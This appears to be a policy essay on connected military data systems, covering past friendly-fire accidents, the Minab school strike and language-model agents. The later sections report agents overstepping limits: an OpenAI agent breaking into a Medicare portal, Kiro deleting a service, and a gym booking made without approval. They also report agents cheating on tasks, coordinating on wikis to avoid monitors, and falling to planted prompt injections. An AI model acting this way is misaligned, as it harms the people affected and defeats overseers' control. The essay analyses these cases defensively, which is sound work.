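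### Ding's explanation: the software was wrong from the start

Ding thinks most theories of military accidents, including Perrow's, begin too late, after the equipment is in use. He blames the "waterfall" method of developing software, in which officials write the requirements, contractors then design and build the system, and users comment mainly in the final tests. This may produce a display that people misread under pressure. Developers may also miss a danger that users would have spotted, or learn of one when the design has become too expensive to change.

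The Tornado shootdown fits this well. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or covered it in operators' training. Pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked onto them so often. The accident therefore owed much to known problems, not to an unforeseeable combination of faults. Ding accepts that the ghost tracks in the F/A-18 case fit Perrow's theory better.

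His earliest case is the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although Aegis had correctly recorded that it was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on the system in the 1970s, had argued unsuccessfully for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without one, operators had to work out the change themselves from readings taken at different times. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the software requirements was a single meeting of a few hours.

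The same case may also be the clearest example of harm caused by a connection. Two American ships tracking the airliner had each given it a different number. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis may have automatically replaced the Vincennes's number, 4474, with the one that the USS Sides had entered. Aegis then attached 4474 to an American jet landing on a carrier far away. When the crew asked about 4474, they would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. But the crew may simply have misread the falling distance to the airliner as a falling altitude.

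Ding replies that even if the numbers did change, the developers should have foreseen the risk and added an alert. That is a fair criticism of the design, but an unplanned interaction can still surprise the crew even if a better development process would have caught it.

Ding's theory explains the other cases less well. He does not discuss the Black Hawks, and a software design flaw would not explain why the AWACS crew kept quiet or why the daily orders left the helicopters out. The Gettysburg, also outside his study, fits better because the IFF fault existed across the fleet and much of the money to fix the software came after the accident. But The War Zone also reports that people had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command. Some of the missing feedback may never have left the Navy. If so, changing how contractors write software would solve only part of the problem.

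For contrast, Ding describes the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which the US Air Force scheduled with software from its own development unit, Kessel Run. The software began to fail because the evacuation involved 2,627 flights, far more than it could comfortably handle. Developers consulted its users and made several repairs within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that this was one mission, and that a scheduling error would have done less damage than a weapon fired by mistake. The comparison is also weak because he selected his other three cases for their accidents. To estimate how much danger the waterfall method adds, he would need to include systems built with it that have worked safely for years.

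He notes that the Navy's report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that built Aegis. Military officers usually staff boards of inquiry and may want to avoid blaming senior procurement officials. An official report that blames only the crew is therefore weak evidence that the software was sound.

Maven began well by Ding's standard, because its developers worked beside soldiers in 90-day cycles. But feedback from one group of users may miss interactions between systems. The ghost tracks, for example, appeared only when several Patriot radars operated near each other, so a crew testing one battery would not have seen them.

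### What carries over to language models

No public account of these accidents mentions a language model, and all but the most recent happened before militaries used such models, so the accidents don't show how often a model makes mistakes. The crews also had less time to decide than officers have for most of the reading and planning that language models now help with. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the Vincennes's crew had about four.

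The Gettysburg's problem could easily recur in a conversation with a model. Suppose an officer asks whether any friendly aircraft are near a given point, and the model queries a tracker that stopped receiving data an hour ago. The tracker returns an empty list, so the model answers that there are none. Engineers can guard against this with ordinary code that attaches the time of the last update to every result and blocks a "no" when the data are too old. The officer would then learn that the answer is unknown, which is much safer than an unsupported "no".

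A track number swap like the one that may have happened on the Vincennes could also mislead an officer using a language model. If the officer follows up with "Is it still descending?", the model has to work out which aircraft "it" refers to, probably from a track number earlier in the conversation. If that number now belongs to another aircraft, the model will correctly answer about that aircraft instead of the one the officer meant.

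A language model might also have saved the Black Hawks, but so might a simple program that used only positions. The AWACS crew had information about both the helicopters' departure and the fighters' unknown contacts, and software that compared the two could have warned the pilots without waiting for anyone to ask. A language model would have added something only if the departure had been in a message that no other software could read.

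### Does the record favour either arrangement?

| Case | Links in place | Missing or faulty | Main source of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Track data shared with another ship | Alert for changed track numbers; display of climb or descent | Disputed: an unplanned interaction or a misread display |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Radio between the fighters and the AWACS | Shared frequency; helicopter times in daily orders | Failure to communicate |
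| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Battalion headquarters | Reliable IFF; tracks from other sensors | Missing information and a known fault |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Battalion headquarters | Reliable IFF; tracks from other sensors | Unplanned interaction between radars, made worse by isolation |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF, Link 16 and CEC | Reliable IFF; awareness that it had failed | Trust in faulty links |
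| Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public |

Death counts do not settle the matter, because the comparison depends almost entirely on one disputed reconstruction of a few minutes aboard the Vincennes in 1988. Twenty-eight people died in the Black Hawk and Tornado cases, where the main problem was missing information. The ghost tracks, an unplanned interaction, contributed to one death. If the track numbers on the Vincennes really did change, the total for unplanned interactions rises to 291.

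The selection of cases also favours connection. All except the Vincennes are friendly-fire incidents, in which someone nearly always lacked information that someone else had. But boards of inquiry don't investigate attacks that a working link prevented, so the benefits of connection are also hard to count.

The accidents therefore support neither separation nor connection as a general policy. They do support one particular link, which shows anyone about to fire where friendly forces are and alerts them when that information stops arriving. This link can use short messages in a fixed format and doesn't need a language model. The accidents are much weaker evidence about a platform such as Maven, because none of the systems involved combined intelligence reports, supply records and targeting in one place.

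## How can an error in one source travel through the shared picture?

A platform such as Maven gives its users a shared picture, which is a common map and set of records built from many sources' reports. If one source is wrong, the mistake can reach everyone who relies on the picture. Many tools may read the same outdated record, or software may merge two different objects into one. One report may also arrive by several paths and look like several reports that agree. According to officials and press accounts, an outdated record contributed to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

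### An old record with many readers

Armed forces keep databases of places they might attack or must avoid. An entry typically gives a site's position, its purpose and who controls it. Once the entry is in a common data model, it supplies the symbol on the map, the description in the target list and an input to weapon-ranking software. A language model also repeats it when an officer asks what is at that location. If the site has become a school since the entry was written, all of these tools repeat the error. An officer who checks the target list against the map will find that they match only because both used the same entry.

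Dates can hide the problem. The platform may store the dates when someone last observed the site, when someone last edited the entry, and when the platform last copied it. An entry based on a seven-year-old satellite image can therefore show today's date. The warning about ageing intelligence in Palantir's targeting application helps only if it uses the observation date.

Even slow change can leave many errors on a long list. If one military site in 200 turned to civilian use each year, a list of 1,000 sites not updated for ten years would have about 49 wrong entries. The true rate is unknown, but some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report.

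### Two objects become one

Data fusion software has to decide which reports concern the same object, and position alone is often a poor guide. If two sensors each locate vehicles with a standard error of 100 metres in each direction, the software must accept pairs of reports up to about 430 metres apart to catch 99 per cent of true matches. With five other vehicles per square kilometre, about three of them will be within that distance of a given report on average. Reducing the limit to 300 metres halves that number, but the software misses one true match in ten, and each time it shows one vehicle as two.

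Speed, direction and vehicle type help rule out wrong matches, but not all of them. A satellite may photograph a missile launcher, and ten minutes later a drone may film a milk lorry nearby. If the software merges the two reports, the map shows a launcher at the lorry's position. Later sightings of the lorry then update the false launcher's position and make it look better supported than either original report. The swapped track number that may have misled the crew of the Vincennes would have caused a similar error by linking a correct description to the wrong aircraft.

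To undo a mistaken merge, an analyst needs the original reports, stored separately, and a list of everything that has used the merged object since. Language models can make the same mistake with names, for instance when two villages share a name or when reports spell a Persian place name differently.

### One report, counted twice

In an invented example, an intelligence section thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a barn contains a missile launcher. An informant then reports one there. In the past, this informant has reported a launcher in 60 per cent of the barns that had one and in 10 per cent of those that didn't. The report is therefore six times as likely if the launcher is there as if it isn't, and under Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by six. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by six gives odds of 1.5, which is a probability of 60 per cent.

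The informant's report also reaches an allied headquarters, which mentions the launcher in its daily summary without naming the source. If the platform treats the summary as a second report, it multiplies the odds by six again. This raises them to 9, a probability of 90 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new about the barn.

| Times the report is counted | Odds | Probability displayed | Probability justified by the evidence |
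|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% | 20% |
| Once | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |
| Twice | 9 | 90% | 60% |
| Three times | 54 | 98% | 60% |

Among 100 such barns, 20 have launchers and 80 don't. The informant correctly reports 12 of the 20, and wrongly reports 8 of the 80. A commander who strikes only when the estimated chance of a launcher is at least 85 per cent leaves all 20 reported barns alone if the platform counts each report once. If it counts each report twice, the commander strikes all 20, expecting to find launchers in 18. Only 12 have one, so eight strikes are mistaken rather than the two the commander had accepted.

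Fusion engineers call this double counting, or "data incest" when information returns to the place it came from. For example, one headquarters sends its estimate to a second, which sends back its own estimate without adding new information, and the first treats the reply as outside confirmation. If software repeats this exchange every minute, both headquarters may soon be almost certain. Double counting can also falsely reassure people, since a mistaken report that a road is clear becomes more convincing each time it returns.

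The factor of six also has to be right. According to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy at identifying objects was about 60 per cent overall but below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. A detection in fog should therefore raise the odds less than the same detection in sunshine.

### What the safeguards cost

The most direct protection is to track provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what was done to it. Each report gets an identifier that stays with every copy, translation and summary. When the allied summary arrives with the identifier of the informant's report, the software recognises it and leaves the odds at 1.5.

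This is fairly easy within one platform, but much harder between countries and older systems, which may have no field for the identifier. Intelligence agencies also remove details to protect their sources. A code can replace an informant's name, but if the code stays the same for months, anyone who reads the reports can see everything the informant has witnessed and may work out who it is. Two analysts may also share only one of their three sources, and a list of identifiers doesn't show how far that source influenced each conclusion.

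When engineers can't trace the overlap, they can use a method that allows for it. The best known is covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates adds their precisions, where precision is one divided by the square of the standard error. Covariance intersection instead takes a weighted average of the precisions, with weights that add up to one, so combining an estimate with its own copy never makes it look more precise.

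For example, one sensor might locate a vehicle to within 20 metres from east to west but only 100 metres from north to south, while a second sensor does the reverse. Ordinary fusion puts the error at about 20 metres in both directions, which is right only if the sensors' errors are independent. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives 28 metres. This figure does not understate the error, however strongly the two sensors' errors are correlated, provided each sensor's stated error is realistic. But if the errors are independent, it overstates the error and loses useful precision.

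In the barn example, an equivalent rule for probabilities would average two estimates of 60 per cent and leave the answer at 60 per cent. That is correct if the second estimate is a copy of the first. But if it comes from an independent informant of the same quality, the correct answer is 90 per cent, and a commander waiting for 85 per cent may wait until the launcher has gone.

Neither method corrects a record that was wrong from the start. Perfect provenance would let an analyst trace ten displays to one outdated entry, but someone would still have to check the site to correct it.

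### How a language model hides the shared origin

A language model makes copies harder to recognise because it rewords what it reads. The informant might report that two long vehicles entered the barn at dusk, and the model's summary for the morning briefing might mention suspected launcher activity at a farm. The two texts share hardly any words, so software that searches for repeated wording will not connect them. If the platform stores the summary as a new document, the summary gets a new date. When another officer asks a week later what evidence there is about the farm, the model finds both documents and answers that two reports point to a launcher, although both come from the same informant.

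Staff officers have always reworded each other's reports, but a model can do it hundreds of times a day. Ordinary software can limit the damage by attaching the identifiers of everything the model read to everything it writes. This record doesn't depend on the model's account of its sources, but if the model read forty documents, it doesn't show which of them supports a particular sentence. Many systems therefore ask the model to cite its sources, but tests in 2025 found these citations were often wrong.

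For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters checked about 3,000 of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, in 31 per cent of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20 per cent. For *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered incorrectly more than 60 per cent of the time. Some cited a republished copy instead of the original, which can make one report look like two.

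Summaries can also leave out doubts expressed in the original. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared models' summaries of scientific papers with summaries written by people, and found that the models' were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations. In the barn example, a summary could turn "possibly a launcher" into "a launcher", and whoever sets the factor for the second document would then set it too high.

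None of these tests used military reports. Finding sources on the open web is also harder than citing from a fixed set of documents, and companies have since replaced many of the models tested. The error rates in Maven could be much lower, but even a low rate matters if each summary becomes a source for the next one.

### What went wrong at Minab?

Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school during classes, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article in Crust News, a small outlet hostile to the Trump administration. The article gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Earlier reports gave more than 170 dead. By the prosecutor's count, 73 of the dead pupils were boys, though many accounts call it a girls' school.

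The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that satellite images showed walls and separate entrances had since divided the two, and that the school had a playground and sports markings. Crust News attributes to the New York Times a preliminary finding that Central Command got the coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose database still treated the school and the compound as one site.

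According to The Decoder, at least one analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in 2019, but the digital intelligence tool they used had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

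Other checks might have caught the mistake. Target vetting, an optional step in American procedure, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but it is unclear whether anyone did it for Minab. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence before the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017.

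The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The findings reached Central Command in April, according to an official quoted in a CNN report carried by KEYT. The official said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran, according to *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026). The mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

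Because the main inquiry is secret, most of this account rests on unnamed officials, and readers can easily count the same official twice. On 11 March, Reuters (2026) cited two sources who said that outdated targeting data may have caused the strike. The New York Times (2026) and a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also relied on officials that day. Nobody outside the newsrooms can tell how many different people the three organisations spoke to. The Decoder credits its account to the Los Angeles Times but says the Defense Intelligence Agency was answering questions from Bloomberg, so the Los Angeles Times may have been reprinting a Bloomberg article. If so, a reader who took the two as confirming each other would have made the same mistake as the platform at the barn. The outdated record is still the best-supported part of the story, because it appears consistently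 from the first accounts to the latest and anyone can check the satellite images.

### Maven's part in the strike

Much less is known about what Maven did. In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was a common human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached a similar conclusion from its own sources. By the autumn, however, Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that the unpublished inquiry blames an overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence and old images, according to Crust News.

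Both versions could be true. Maven could have read the outdated entry correctly and put the compound on a list, and a person could have approved it without looking at a recent image. The software would then have worked as intended, and the error would have come from the database and the missing check. In that case, "overreliance" would describe people's behaviour more than a fault in the program. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but that doesn't show how carefully anyone examined the target.

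The language model's part is even less clear. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested about 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither report establishes whether a language model read, summarised or ranked the entry for the school, so no public evidence shows that rewording hid the origin of the data at Minab.

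The same kind of accident happened long before Maven. In May 1999, American forces mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav arms agency and bombed it, killing three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to check the target still listed the embassy at its old address. Several offices had reviewed the target, but their checks relied on databases with the same error.

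Belgrade suggests that an outdated database could have led to the Minab strike without any AI. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that it can amplify existing failures. Here, it could most plausibly have done so by speeding up targeting. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each strike. But planners may have prepared this target weeks or months before the war, so it is unknown whether time was short.

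### When a shared picture catches the error

The analyst's note is also an argument for joining systems. It was correct and had been in an American intelligence tool for nearly seven years, but the people who chose the target could not see it. A shared platform would have put the note, which described a school, at the same coordinates as the official entry, which described a military site. Even a simple program could then have blocked the target until someone looked at a new image.

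A language model could make such a check more useful. An analyst may describe a new wall, a second entrance and markings for a ball game without using the word "school". Software that searches for terms from a list of protected buildings would find nothing, but a language model would probably recognise the description and could flag it. The model's rewording concealed a copy in the barn example, but here its ability to connect different wordings could expose a contradiction.

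Some targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. Even a fairly inaccurate check could save work. If 20 sites on a list of 1,000 were wrong, and the check caught 80 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest, reviewers would get 65 warnings, 16 of them genuine. Examining 65 sites closely is far more practical than examining 1,000, though the check would miss four wrong sites. An enemy could also label a real headquarters as a clinic on a public map, so reviewers should re-examine flagged sites rather than have them removed from the list automatically.

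However, double counting can hide the contradiction. In another invented case, an old database entry makes a headquarters 95 per cent sure that a site is military, odds of 19 to 1. A recent and correct note describes a playground, which divides the odds by 20 and leaves the probability at 49 per cent, low enough that almost any officer would stop. But if two summaries of the old entry also arrive, and the software treats each as a new report that multiplies the odds by six, the probability rises to 97 per cent. Designers can prevent this by showing the conflicting reports side by side, each with its origin and the date of the observation, and by not using an average to decide what a building is.

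Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could catch the next outdated entry if the AI compares the entry with information from outside the same database. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was that no one would check the answer afterwards. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. Central Command could test its new checks by running them on the target list from 28 February and counting how many other outdated entries they find.

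## What happens when language-model agents act across several systems?

A wrong database entry does harm only when someone relies on it. An agent can act on the entry, for example by sending a fuel tanker to a depot that closed last month. The transport database then correctly shows a tanker at the closed depot, and the next planner may conclude that the depot is open. How likely this is today depends on which systems military agents can change. The Pentagon's published figures are little help in determining this, because they mostly count office assistants.

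### What the Pentagon has fielded

Most of the agents in those figures are on GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its staff commercial language models. In March 2026 the portal gained Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets people with no programming skills build an assistant by describing what they want. Google's examples include drafting award submissions and breaking a large goal into a checklist (Kelly, *Gemini for Government*, 2026). By mid-April users had built more than 103,000 agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026).

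A month later Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil had deployed over 60,000 agents. He was probably counting agents in use, while the April figure covered every agent anyone had built, but neither official defined the term. The 103,000 agents were used in about 180,000 sessions a week, where a session is one person using one agent once. That averages fewer than two sessions per agent, and a few popular agents accounted for thousands each, so many of the others can hardly have been used.

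In September, however, a US official said of GenAI.mil, "I can't build agents" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The article prints the remark below a photograph of sailors in Hawaii learning to build agents in July. The official also complained that the portal had no API access, so other programs couldn't call its models, and that it didn't work inside an email inbox. The official was comparing it with a Claude subscription used at home, and therefore probably meant an agent that works in other software, whereas Agent Designer makes assistants that mostly stay inside the portal. ChatGPT joined the portal on 31 August with similar features, namely chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). It is also possible that the official had no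 access to Agent Designer.

If that reading is right, the 60,000 agents are mostly office assistants. A user gives one some documents, it returns a draft, and the user carries the draft to the next system, much as the analyst in the swivel chair did. Some may read more widely, since the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* said agents could take in "various data sources". Their security authorisation covers sensitive but unclassified information. A bad draft can mislead its reader, but such an assistant can't alter a fuel record or a target list.

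Agent Network is much closer to operations. It was still a plan in the January strategy, but the Pentagon launched it on 25 June, MeriTalk reports. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. The network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders targeting options "within seconds", according to Defense One (2026). European Command is also developing what Stanley called an "Agentic Warfighting CCMD" (combatant command). He said only that it is meant to improve decision-making and automate processes. The command has already built its main operational picture on Maven, so its agents would probably work there too.

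| Programme | Reported work | Can its agents change records in other systems? |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil assistants | Drafts, summaries, checklists, image descriptions | Apparently not |
| Agent Network | Scanning intelligence and operational systems, presenting options | Not public |
| European Command's project | Decision support, process automation | Not public |

The Pentagon says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own. Even if that is accurate, the agents may still have a good deal of influence. If they find 400 possible targets and show a commander five, the commander chooses among those five and no person considers the other 395.

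The separation between office assistants and operational agents may not last. At a conference in September, a senior official said the Pentagon would extend the newest commercial models to its secret and top-secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Stanley said at the same conference that the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents. His office was renamed the "Super Intelligence Office" in November, but its programmes continue unchanged, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

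### Reports that an agent takes for orders

Suppose a transport company sends its drivers the message "Cancel all deliveries over the north bridge until further notice." An agent at brigade headquarters summarises the day's messages and also has permission to change delivery orders. It should include the message in its summary. If it obeys the message instead, four battalions that the company doesn't serve lose their deliveries.

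This example involved no attack. The company sent a correct message to the right people, and the agent's permissions were properly granted. When the systems were separate, the message could not have cancelled another company's deliveries, because the transport database accepted only its own forms.

An agent can mistake text in a document for an instruction because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one run of text. Developers train models to tell instructions from information, and the models have improved, but they can still get this wrong. An enemy who expects an agent to read a text can write it so that the agent mistakes it for an instruction. A closed network doesn't keep such texts out, since intelligence services collect what their enemies write. Maven takes in intercepted signals and, in *The Economist*'s example, a Telegram message.

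Debenedetti, Zhang, Balunović and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, gave agents 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging programs, and planted instructions in the data the agents had to read. The instructions diverted the best-performing agents in fewer than a quarter of attempts, and a program that screened for them reduced this to 8 per cent. Newer models would probably do better, but 8 per cent would be far too high for an agent that could change a target's coordinates, because an enemy can try many times.

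Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried a different remedy in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model sees only the user's request and writes the tool calls in advance. A second model, which cannot call any tools, extracts values such as dates and names from the documents. Ordinary code tracks where each value came from and checks it against a set of rules before each call. This design completed 77 per cent of the same tasks with provable security, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent.

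Losing seven tasks in a hundred seems a small drawback. In the bridge example, the plan would be "read the messages, write a summary". No message could cause a cancellation, because the plan contains no call that cancels anything. But the design does not protect against false information, so a planted report could still give the wrong position for a bridge, and the agent would put it in the summary.

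Some army documents are orders, which creates a further difficulty that the simulated offices mostly lacked. An agent helping to carry out a division's written order can't treat the whole document only as information. Whether it should obey a text depends on who sent it and what authority the sender has. Ordinary software can check this with a digital signature, so designers could let signed orders start a plan and have the agent treat all other text as something to report.

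### Permitted steps, unwanted result

An agent can also follow its instructions and still do something nobody wanted. Suppose it has to get a battalion refuelled by six in the morning. It is allowed to look up tankers, release unused reservations, and assign free tankers to units. It finds a reserved tanker with no delivery order attached, releases the reservation, and assigns the tanker to the battalion. The tanker had been reserved for a field hospital, which had arranged the delivery by telephone, so the system had no record of the order. The agent had permission to take each step, but no officer would have approved taking the hospital's fuel.

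The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, described a similar case at an Australian gym, where an AI assistant booked classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. Breaking Defense, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that an Amazon agent called Kiro, assigned to upgrade a software service, deleted the service and started again without needing anyone's permission, and that the service was down for 13 hours.

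Permission systems normally check one tool call at a time, so they miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions. If an agent has 20 permitted actions, testers can try each of them in an afternoon, but a six-step task allows 64 million sequences of those actions. Most of these sequences are pointless, and the harmful ones are hard to identify because the harm often depends on facts outside the sequence, such as a telephone call from a hospital.

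Checking the outcome is more practical. Before the agent's plan takes effect, ordinary code could calculate how much fuel every unit will have over the next two days and block any plan that leaves a hospital short. That would catch the problem in the tanker example even though no database recorded the telephone call. Human approval also works better when the officer reviews the plan's overall effect. An officer who approves the three steps separately will see "release unused reservation" and have no reason to refuse. A single screen listing what the plan takes, and from whom, gives the officer a reason to question it.

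An agent needs an easy way to report that it has failed, and a limit on how long it keeps trying. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI found that agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task and a great deal of time and computing to spend on it (technical report summarised in Fortune, 2026). Headquarters set impossible tasks fairly often without knowing it, for example by asking for a tanker when none is free within a day's drive.

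Agents also sometimes satisfy the wording of a task without doing the work. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by the AI evaluation organisation METR, includes more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. An agent told to update every readiness report could copy yesterday's figures under today's date. The report would pass an automatic check but would be more misleading than one that still carried yesterday's date.

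### Mistakes that pass from agent to agent

When several agents divide the work, each uses the others' output as input. Suppose an intelligence agent confuses two bridges with the same name and records the wrong one as destroyed. A route agent then sends convoys south, and a supply agent moves fuel south to meet them. A planning agent sees this and concludes that the southern road is the main route of advance. Only the first agent made a mistake, but if someone corrects the bridge entry the next morning, the convoys and fuel will still be in the wrong place and the plan will still be based on the wrong road.

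If five agents work in a chain and each introduces a mistake 5 per cent of the time, the final result will be wrong about 23 per cent of the time. If each agent also corrects half of the mistakes it receives, the figure falls to about 9 per cent. Whether a team of agents is safer than a single agent therefore depends a good deal on how well they check each other's work.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising teams of agents across 180 combinations of task, model and team structure. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each arrangement had the same tools and computing budget. By the paper's measure, agents that worked separately and pooled their results amplified errors 17-fold relative to a single agent. A coordinating agent that reviewed the others' work reduced this to about fourfold. These factors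 are more useful for comparing the two structures than for predicting how often a real team will fail. They can't be ratios of failed tasks, because a single agent that fails more than 6 per cent of the time cannot fail 17 times as often.

The effect of using several agents depended heavily on the task. A team with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. On this evidence, a team of agents is a reasonable choice for scanning many intelligence feeds at once, which is part of Agent Network's job, but looks like a poor one for planning the order in which units should cross a river.

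*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also found that poor checking was a common fault. It examined more than 1,600 recorded runs of seven multi-agent systems. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 87 per cent, but they are not comparable because the systems attempted different tasks. Some agents ignored information from other agents, lost track of their roles, or stopped before the result had been verified. Reorganising ChatDev, a simulated software company, raised its success rate by about 16 percentage points, but it still failed more than half of its tasks. The models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3, are now several generations old. Today's models would fail less often, but a system's designers would still need to specify which agent is responsible for checking the bridge.

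None of these teams had a hidden way to communicate, but in real use, agents can influence each other through any page or record they can both read and write. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 100 messages on public text-sharing sites while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. They also left each other links on a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. Another Fortune article (2026) reported that agents made over 15,000 edits to a little-used German programming wiki and used many of them to share ways to cheat or avoid human monitors.

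A military platform has many places where one agent could leave text that another reads, such as the remarks on a target card, the comments in a shared document and the notes field of a supply request. Suppose one agent writes "route confirmed" in a notes field to record that it has finished a step, and another agent treats the note as confirmation from the engineers that the road is safe. A reviewer who looked only at the tool connections between the two agents would conclude that neither could affect the other.

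### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

The best-documented case of an agent reaching a government system it should not have is civilian. In June 2026 OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

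The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a weakness in the portal and got in without an account. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

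The effects were minor, but nobody noticed the incident for a long time. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September and criticised both the delay and the choice of inbox, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI later apologised and set up an Australian task force (*OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, The Queenslander, 2026).

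This incident involved one agent and one badly protected server, so it is weak evidence about teams of agents or shared data. It is more useful as evidence about how systems become connected. When the institute's data turned out to be unavailable, the agent linked OpenAI's research tools to the portal's internal files, a connection no engineer had built. Counting the adapters attached to a hub such as Maven therefore covers only the connections people have built, and an agent with enough skill and freedom can add more during a task.

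The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that the government had well-tested procedures for malicious cyber attacks, but that they were not designed to recognise this new kind of incident. Its recommendations included replacing old technology and putting fewer systems on the open internet.

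### How much of this applies to a military network?

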